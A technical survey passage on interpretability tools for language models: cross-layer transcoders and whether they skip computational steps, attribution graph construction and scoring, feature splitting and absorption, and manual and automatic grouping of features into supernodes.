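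The other features were also unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and about half of the shared features were copies of neurons. Their test covers only small changes around each input, so the remaining features may still describe larger changes better.

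Dataset features can also be a problem for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer and passed their activations through one learned linear map. This reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones. So some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without helping to preserve the model's predictions. Training on a layer's output brings the features closer to the computation, but the squared error still rewards capturing any variation in that output, whether or not later layers use it.

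Transcoders find some features that individual neurons do not capture. For about three quarters of the common two-word phrases they tested, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was active on the phrase in the text that activated the feature most. They found such a neuron for almost none of the phrases. They were unsure whether, or how far, the original model represents these features.

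## Features trained to span several layers

A circuit built from one transcoder per layer can contain the same information many times. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer Anthropic research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph for this prompt had a path of length 7 consisting of only Copenhagen features. A reader has to inspect each of these features to learn little more than that the prompt mentions Copenhagen.

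SAEs at different layers can learn duplicate features simply because the residual stream carries vectors forward. A transcoder, however, models only what one MLP layer adds to the stream, so if transcoders at several layers have near-identical features, those layers must be adding much the same thing.

Normalisation is one reason that several MLP layers write the same information to the residual stream. In many models the stream gets exponentially longer from layer to layer, and each layer divides it by a measure of its length before reading it. Suppose a vector of length 1 represents Copenhagen in a stream of length 10, so its relative size is 0.1. If later layers double the length of the stream by writing other things, the relative size falls to 0.05 and the information gets harder to read. To bring it back to 0.1, MLP layers have to add another vector of length 1 in the same direction.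 The transcoder for each layer that adds part of this vector then has a Copenhagen feature to learn. Ameisen and colleagues call this repeated writing amplification, and they found the same growth of the stream in their 18-layer model.

Several layers may also compute a feature together, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. If neurons in layer 4 produce 60% of a vector and neurons in layer 5 produce the other 40%, both from the same earlier information, then transcoders trained separately on the two layers will learn two features for one step of the computation.

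### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

The duplicates can be avoided by training the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that has one list of features for several layers. Its encoder reads the activations x₁ to xₙ of n layers at once, and it has a separate decoder for each layer:

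f = ReLU( E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + Eₙxₙ + c )

x̂ₗ = Dₗ f + bₗ for each layer l

A single feature can represent a vector that persists through ten layers. It has an output direction for each layer, and these can differ if the vector changes a little along the way. But the feature's strength depends on late layers as well as early ones, so it has no definite place in the order of the computation. This makes it awkward to use in a circuit, where causes have to come before effects.

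The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) restores the order. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the input of MLP layer l and yₗ is its output, the strengths of the features at layer l are

fₗ = JumpReLU( Eₗ xₗ )

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The features of layer l and all earlier layers then rebuild the output together:

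ŷₗ = D₁ₗ f₁ + D₂ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗₗ fₗ

The matrix D₂ₗ, for example, holds the vectors that features at layer 2 write to layer l. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders at once to reduce

loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh( c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ )

The second sum runs over every feature in every layer. Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors end to end. The researcher chooses λ and c. The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input near zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss, however strong it is.

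One Copenhagen feature that writes to seven layers gives a lower loss than seven features that each write to one. The CLT for the 18-layer model collapsed the whole Copenhagen chain into features at layer 1.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a much larger decoder than a set of per-layer transcoders, because each layer needs a matrix for its own output and one for every later layer. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT has 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, since a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same performance. Their largest CLT for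 the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they trained a CLT with 30 million features, which had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

The simplest way to use a CLT is to substitute it for all the MLP layers and run the resulting replacement model by itself. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. Running the replacement model by itself is a strict test, because errors in early layers feed into later ones. But a model that differs from the original this often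 is a poor guide to it, so the researchers build a more accurate "local replacement model" for each prompt they study.

Researchers run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and rescaling factors, as they do with ordinary transcoders. They also add an error term at each layer and token position to correct for the cross-layer transcoder's mistakes.

With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt. It would do so even with a very bad CLT, because the error terms would supply almost everything. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are good, so it is important to know how much of the result depends on the error terms.

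The graph has four kinds of node. The embeddings, at the bottom, are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. The features active at each token position are above them, along with error nodes, which, unlike the features, have no incoming links, only outgoing ones. The nodes at the top are the likely output tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

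A link from one feature to another equals the strength of the first feature times a virtual weight, as with ordinary transcoders. But a CLT feature can write to several layers before the second feature reads the stream, and the virtual weight has to include all of those writes. Suppose a layer-1 feature writes (1, 0) to the output of layer 1, (0, 2) to layer 2 and (3, 3) to layer 3, and a layer-3 feature has the input direction (1, 0.5). The layer-3 feature reads the stream before the third MLP layer writes to it, so only the first two vectors count. They add up to (1, 2), whose dot product with (1, 0.5) is 2. If the layer-1 feature has a strength of 3, the link is 6, ignoring rescaling.

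When the two features are at different token positions, attention heads carry the information between them. The weight is the sum over all routes through the heads and along the stream. Each route is a fixed linear map because the attention patterns are frozen. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the links into a feature, and these links add up exactly to the input to the feature's JumpReLU. The graph therefore accounts for the full strength of every active feature, though it takes the attention patterns as given.

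Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues replace each link with its absolute value and divide it by the total of all links into the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Call the table of these shares A. Then A² contains the combined shares of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

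gives the total influence of each node on each other node.

Suppose a small graph has one output token, a late feature, an early feature and one embedding. The output gets 60% of its input from the late feature, 20% from the early feature and 20% from an error node. The late feature gets 75% of its input from the early feature and 25% from a second error node. The early feature gets all of its input from the embedding. The early feature's influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, which is more than the late feature's 0.6, although the early feature's direct link to the output is a third as strong.

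Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for up to 80% of the total influence on the output. They then prune the links between these nodes in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes, and a node threshold of 95% would have left 236. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two strong links that cancel each other out both count as influential. Finally, they group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library for finding circuits of this kind.

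### Shorter paths and higher scores

Three measures describe how such graphs differ between CLTs and per-layer transcoders, and all three can be computed for the small graph above.

The average path length is the average number of links on the paths from the embeddings to the output, with each path weighted by its influence. In the small graph, the path through the early feature alone has two links and a weight of 0.2. The path through both features has three links and a weight of 0.45, so the average is about 2.7.

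The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from embeddings rather than error nodes. Here it is 0.65, because one error node contributes 0.2 directly and the other contributes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 through the late feature.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The share is 0.8 for the output, 0.75 for the late feature and 1 for the early feature, so the score is 0.84.

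Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, using 10 million features in each case. On an analogy between capitals, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders. These numbers come from single example graphs, but averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured the CLT. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs' scores more than any other change of method.

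The replacement score rises a lot while completeness barely rises, probably because errors compound along a path only in the replacement score. In a chain where every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and the rest from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 whatever the chain's length. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for a chain of two links and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for a chain of four. Most of the CLT's advantage on the examiner prompt could therefore come from shorter paths, with each step explained about as well as before. Whether the shorter paths are an improvement depends on whether the model really performs the steps they leave out.

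In the Copenhagen example, many of them were probably just amplification. Removing them makes the graph much easier to read and more robust, because a long chain breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for one of its links, and the researcher can't trace the path back any further. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains none of this. Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that if the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

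### The XOR network

The Copenhagen graph leaves open which of the two transcoders is right, because nobody knows what the 18-layer model really does. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each of the four inputs is 1 or −1 and "a XOR b" is true if a and b differ. The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

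e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they are equal. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the first layer gives e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true.

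Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read e, f, g and h and was active only when the expression was true, like the real neuron. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer on any input. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four features each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and four others responded when one of the pairs was equal.

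On the input above, a CLT of this kind needs only one active feature. Ignoring the rescaling that Lange and colleagues applied to the data, its strength could be

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

which is 4 − 3 = 1 on this input and 0 on the other 15. Its first decoder writes 1 to e and 1 to h, and its second decoder writes 1 to i. All these values are correct. But in the resulting graph, the inputs lead to e, h and i in parallel, whereas in the real network the inputs lead to e and h, and these lead to i.

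Setting h to 0 after the first layer distinguishes the two accounts. The real second layer then computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes to false. In the replacement model, i is still 1 because the feature that writes it depends only on a, b, c and d.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

The loss of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no term for matching the model's intermediate steps, and its sparsity penalty is lower when one feature writes to many layers than when a separate feature writes to each. Suppose a feature needs a decoder vector of length 1 for every layer it writes to. The penalty uses the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which is √N for N layers. One feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a decoder length of 3, while nine features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9.

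The tanh increases the single feature's relative advantage. If c and the feature strengths are all 1, the penalty is tanh 3, or about 1.0 in units of λ, for the single feature and 9 × tanh 1, or about 6.9, for the nine features. Once a first-layer feature is active for some other reason, letting it write to later layers too adds very little to the penalty. TopK CLTs have no such penalty, so writing to more layers adds nothing.

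A lookup table of this kind needs a feature for each input combination that makes the output true. An AND of two XORs has four such combinations, and an AND of ten XORs has 1,024. Only one of the 1,024 features is active at a time, and the penalty applies only to active features, so the limit on the table is the size of the dictionary. Large CLTs have millions of features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may still be infeasible for much of what a real model computes, in which case the CLT would have to keep the intermediate steps.

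Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do keep some intermediate steps. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for the last digits of the two numbers. These lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain why at least one intermediate step is needed. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, so if it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. CLT graphs also show Haiku going from Dallas to Texas to Austin when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. How many intermediate steps the loss removes is an open question.

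### GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, they should rely more on features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using the same data and 10,000 features per layer for both. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar in every layer, even though the researchers had trained those layers jointly too. This makes it unlikely that the CLT uses more features early on simply because the activations there take more features to represent.

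They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random internet sentences. They give the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in the figure caption. For each graph, they added up the positive links and calculated what share came from features up to each layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

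Both results fit the objection, but a CLT that only merged real duplicates would also move features to early layers. If a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 correctly replaces seven later ones, the early layers end up with a larger share of the features. The results show that CLTs shift a great deal of the explanation towards the input, but not how much of that shift is wrong. Different developers also produced the two kinds of transcoder in the Gemma comparison, so other differences in training may have contributed to that result.

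A case study of Gemma-2-2B illustrates the disagreement. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group is not specific to the licence, since it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When Lange and colleagues steered these features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

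They found no counterpart to this group in the CLT. Its graph connects the output mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. The per-layer graph suggests that the model uses general grammar plus a small memorised correction, while the CLT graph suggests that it has memorised the whole sequence.

The steering result is decent evidence that later layers respond to the verb-list features. It doesn't show how the model normally arrives at "sell", because steering along a direction can change the output even if that direction usually has little effect. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT might be right here and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found little difference overall in how closely the two kinds of replacement model matched the original model's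 responses to perturbations. That is evidence against CLTs being far less faithful in general, though particular skipped steps could easily go unnoticed in an average.

### The discussion that followed

The CLT for the XOR network matches the real network on all the training data. In the online discussion of this work, one reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. One such input is a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0. The real network gives e = 2 and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but the lookup feature described above gives ReLU(2 + 1 − 3) = 0, as do the three similar features for the other true combinations.

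Lange liked the idea but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct behaviour on new inputs. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly using different circuits, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. The CLT fails by both definitions on the XOR network. The choice of definition matters more for amplification in real models, where a merged feature may predict the output correctly on every input of interest and still leave out what the layers do in between.

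Another reader doubted the licence example, saying it might show only that this CLT happened to miss a feature. Lange answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, and that more case studies were under way.

Lange and colleagues also suggested a test for whether merging features across layers is justified or skips a step, which is to block what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should survive if the layers jointly produce one feature, but break if the later layer transforms what the earlier one computed, as it does when h is set to 0 in the XOR network. The test is hard to apply in a language model, where the intermediate result has no known direction of its own. Amplification is a borderline case, because a layer that strengthens the Copenhagen signal may rely on earlier layers having already strengthened it.

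### CLT training after the objection

Lange and colleagues considered the most promising remedy to be a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer. A feature that writes to nine layers would then be penalized as much as nine separate features. They had not tried this, but a reader who had experimented with it in CLTs for the Qwen 3 models informally reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may partly explain this single result, since it still caps the penalty on any one feature at λ.

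They also proposed letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. The limit would prevent the longest jumps, but not the one in the XOR network, whose two layers are adjacent.

Improvements to CLT training in 2026 have mostly addressed problems other than skipped steps. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released an open library and used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, and they name frozen attention patterns, training cost and better objectives as the main open problems. When they tried to optimise the replacement score directly, the results were unstable and noisy. Stable optimisation would not have fixed skipped steps either, because the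 CLT for the XOR network already has the maximum score of 1 on both measures. It rebuilds every output exactly, so its graphs contain no influence from error nodes.

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced a new training method. They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 360 active features per token. In one version, each layer has ten active features. In the version they recommend, the 360 features are selected from all layers together, and a feature's score is its strength times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Other things being equal, a feature that writes to more layers is therefore more likely to be selected.

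In this competition, most of the active features came from the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, but some early layers also had more than their reconstruction error would suggest. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features on average, and layer 36 had 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the pattern with Lange and colleagues' observation that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty, but they did not test whether their CLTs skip steps.

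Giving every layer ten active features forces late layers to use features of their own. This is similar to another remedy that Lange and colleagues had proposed, a penalty on uneven numbers of active features. The version with ten features per layer had a replacement score of 0.577 and a completeness score of 0.894, while the version with competition had scores of 0.617 and 0.902. A developer who goes by these scores will choose the version with competition, which relies less on late features, but could not tell from either score whether it skipped more steps.

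## Merging features into higher-level ones

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes many of the copies of a feature that would otherwise appear in successive layers. It is less effective at reducing overlap between different features in the same layer that have nearly the same function. Merging replaces several such features with one node, whose strength is usually the sum of theirs.

Researchers sometimes merge features that have little in common but play the same role on one prompt. They also merge features to reassemble a concept that the dictionary has split into many narrow features. They may also merge features for combinations, such as "red square" and "red circle", to get the variable "red".

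Whether a merger loses anything depends on what later layers do with the features. Suppose two features have strengths f₁ and f₂, and a later feature receives the input

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂.

If both weights are 2, the input to the later feature is 2(f₁ + f₂), so the later feature depends only on the sum and one node is enough. If the weights are 2 and −1, the input can be very different for the same sum, so the merged node is misleading.

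### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a large dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Ameisen and colleagues tested how much it occurs in the CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features seemed less general in larger CLTs.

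Splitting a feature can improve a dictionary's score. If the vectors for "during" in a novel and in a medical report differ slightly, one shared direction leaves an error on both. Two narrow features remove the error, and since only one of them is active at a time, L0 stays the same. Each narrow feature may be interpretable, but a circuit that contains one of them shows little of how the model produces "during" in general. A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the computation.

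Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some of the inputs where the broad one should be active. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppose every US city adds a vector p of length 1 to the activation, and New York also adds a perpendicular vector r of length 1. A dictionary with one feature along p and one along r must use both to rebuild p + r, and their strengths add up to 2. If the second feature points along p + r instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, and its general city feature is off when the text mentions New York.

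Absorption makes the circuit for New York look different from the one for Chicago even if the model processes the two cities in the same way. The researcher has to merge the New York feature with the general one to fix this. Searching for features that are active together won't find the pair, because absorption keeps the two from being active at the same time.

A dictionary can also err in the other direction, by keeping a general feature and dropping the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, though they distinguish it from the earlier meaning. They calculated when it gives a lower loss. Suppose k members of a family, such as fruits, are active at once, each with the vector v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family and the perpendicular vectors rᵢ are specific to its members. If each active feature costs λ, separate features cost kλ and leave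 no error. A single feature along v costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The two are equal when

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active members and about 0.33 with four. With one active member, the general feature never has the lower loss because it saves nothing.

The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, and trained SAEs roughly followed it in 12 of 16 such settings. The evidence from Pythia-160M is weaker. The relation between general and specific directions in its SAEs followed the predicted order on held-out word families, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. But the researchers developed this measure after finding that family size dominated their preregistered one, and they used a different version of it at each layer. Steering with general and specific directions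 also had the same median effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the general one.

### Supernodes made by hand

Circuit researchers have mostly dealt with splitting by grouping features into supernodes after building the attribution graph for a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters. The three features have positive links to the same later nodes, so the researchers put them in one "Digital" supernode.

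On a prompt about digital cameras, the meaning of "digital" would matter more than its first letter, and the features might need to be grouped differently. A supernode is therefore a claim about features' roles on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues even include features with several unrelated meanings if one of the meanings is relevant. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode is more strongly active on the word "synergy".

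Ameisen and colleagues group features that have similar contexts, effects on the output or links, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. Features in a group should generally promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. The researchers tried clustering features automatically by output direction and by links in the graph, but in 2025 they found no automatic method that covered the range of groupings they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping by hand also makes prompts hard to compare, since different features from a broad category may be active on each.

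The links between supernodes are weighted averages. For a source group S and a target group T, the formula is

link = Σₜ eₜ Aₜ / Σₜ eₜ

where Aₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from S, eₜ is the share that comes from outside T, and the sums run over the nodes in T. Suppose T has two nodes. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from S. The second gets half its input from the first node and 20% from S. The link is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47, compared with 0.4 for a plain average. The second node counts for less because much of its input comes from inside the group.

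To test a supernode, researchers usually multiply all its members' strengths by the same factor and measure the effect. This is a good test of whether the group matters but not of whether its members belong together. If their combined direct input to a later feature is 5, doubling every member makes it 10, whether the original 5 was 2 + 3 or 9 − 4. Changing the members one at a time would distinguish these cases.

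The size of the effect also depends on how finely the dictionary has split the concept. In the acronym example, the supernode for "say D_" has six features and the one for "say _A" has only one. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had little effect on the output, partly because this feature acts on the output indirectly. The researchers had to steer five times as hard to see an effect.

A supernode's effect equals the sum of its members' effects only if the members don't interact in later layers. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this for SAE features in three models on six tasks. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and position, removed various subsets, and predicted each subset's effect by adding up an estimated effect for each feature. The predicted and actual rankings of the subsets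 had an average correlation of 0.978, which rose to 0.996 when the prediction included interactions between pairs of features. For steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587 without these interactions and 0.779 with them. Adding up effects therefore seems a good approximation for removing features on simple tasks, but a risky one for harder interventions. The 16 features were chosen for how active they were rather than for a shared role, so a real supernode might behave differently.

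### Automatic grouping

Annotating a single graph by hand can take one or two hours. Several newer methods automate the work, and they differ mainly in what the features in a group must have in common.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by causes and effects. They applied the method to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it also works with learned features. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate one list showing how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and another showing how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. They compare two neurons' lists by cosine similarity and combine the input similarity a and the output similarity b with the harmonic mean:

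similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Negative input or output similarities count as zero. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the combined similarity is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions therefore tend to fall into different groups. The method averages the similarities over prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups whose members are strongly similar. The researcher must choose the number of groups.

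On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on all the outputs, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means. But they were not sharply separated, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of choice. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares similarity within groups to similarity with the nearest other group, was only 0.19.

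A language model then writes a label for each group, and another model tries to predict the group's lists from the label. Arora and colleagues tested this step on eight groups that people had made. For inputs, the predictions correlated with the real values at 0.77 for the model's labels and 0.78 for a human expert's. For outputs, the correlations were 0.81 for the model's labels and 0.65 for the expert's.

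Switching off the groups had sensible effects. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that are active on the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the responses were then incoherent. These results make the groups useful for finding what drives a behaviour, even if another way of dividing up the neurons would have worked as well.

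Another approach is to vary the prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses a language model to write four or five related prompts for each original, then applies fixed rules to sort the features by where they are active across all of them. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the related prompts, it was most active on whatever small word came just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

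Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing features for one state, amplifying those for Texas, and checking whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with Texas groups made by people. It never worked with random features matched for number and layer, and it worked for at most six states with the most influential features in the graph. The comparison with people tests only the Texas groups, since the groups for the original state were automatic in both cases.

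The swap's success rate varied widely by subject. It was 72.8% over all pairs of states, 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders, and 18.9% for painters' first names. A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of groups and steering strengths worked. The random features also got more than one attempt, with three random sets for each pair and a search over steering strengths.

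*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model groups features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicates and moves misplaced features. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

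Patel and colleagues compared the automatic supernodes with those that people had made in 15 annotated graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick out the member of a supernode from ten feature descriptions. It was right 80.8% of the time for automatic supernodes of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% for the human ones. This test favours the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini had formed its supernodes from descriptions. When the model had to pick out texts that activate a member, the two kinds scored almost the same, at 81.7% and 81.8%. Random groups scored 54.7%, slightly above chance.

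On 100 questions like the Dallas one, about US states and countries, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step (Texas in the Dallas question) in 97 cases. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and can infer from it which intermediate step to expect. But suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so they were not just plausible labels. The method did worse on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It also ignores the links between features, and two features with similar descriptions may have quite different effects later in the network.

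Anthropic's 2025 finding that no automatic method was sufficient is therefore out of date for simple factual questions. There is much less evidence that automatic methods are sufficient for circuits whose structure nobody knows in advance.

### Dictionaries with several levels

Grouping features into supernodes is a way to fix a dictionary after training. Ameisen and colleagues suspected it would be better to train a dictionary with both general and specific features, so that researchers could choose the level they needed.

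The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the features of the smaller ones. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, the loss adds up the errors at several sizes:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

The smallest dictionary is trained to reconstruct the input without the specific features, which discourages absorption. In the New York example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general city feature. If that feature is off for New York, the dictionary misses all of p + r, and the squared error is 2. If it is active at strength 1, only r is missing, and the error is 1. In the ordinary SAE, absorption reduced the sum of the strengths from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 0.59λ. Here absorption also adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only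 if λ is above about 1.7.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs on the benchmark SAEBench, with competitive reconstructions. They also produced fewer features that combine several concepts. However, the nested loss takes more compute and doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same general features. *C²R* (2026), by contrast, describes the reconstructions as compromised by the nesting and proposes a direct penalty on redundant feature activity instead.

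Matryoshka SAEs do not record which specific feature belongs to which general one, so researchers usually treat two features as parent and child if the general one is active on nearly all the tokens where the specific one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule produces false pairs. One feature with no apparent meaning was active on 20% of tokens and therefore looked like the parent of most other features. Another, for times such as "today" and "morning", was very weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so the feature for those words looked like its child.

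Cao and colleagues also require the parent's and child's output directions to point the same way as a linear probe trained to detect the child's concept. The score for a pair is the lower of the two similarities, so a parent that contributes nothing to the concept gets a low score. Their Tree SAE builds this parent-child structure into training. A child can be active only when its parent is, the loss measures reconstruction at every level, and training periodically moves inactive children to other parents. They report that it finds far more coherent families than earlier designs and does about as well or better on absorption, splitting and reconstruction.

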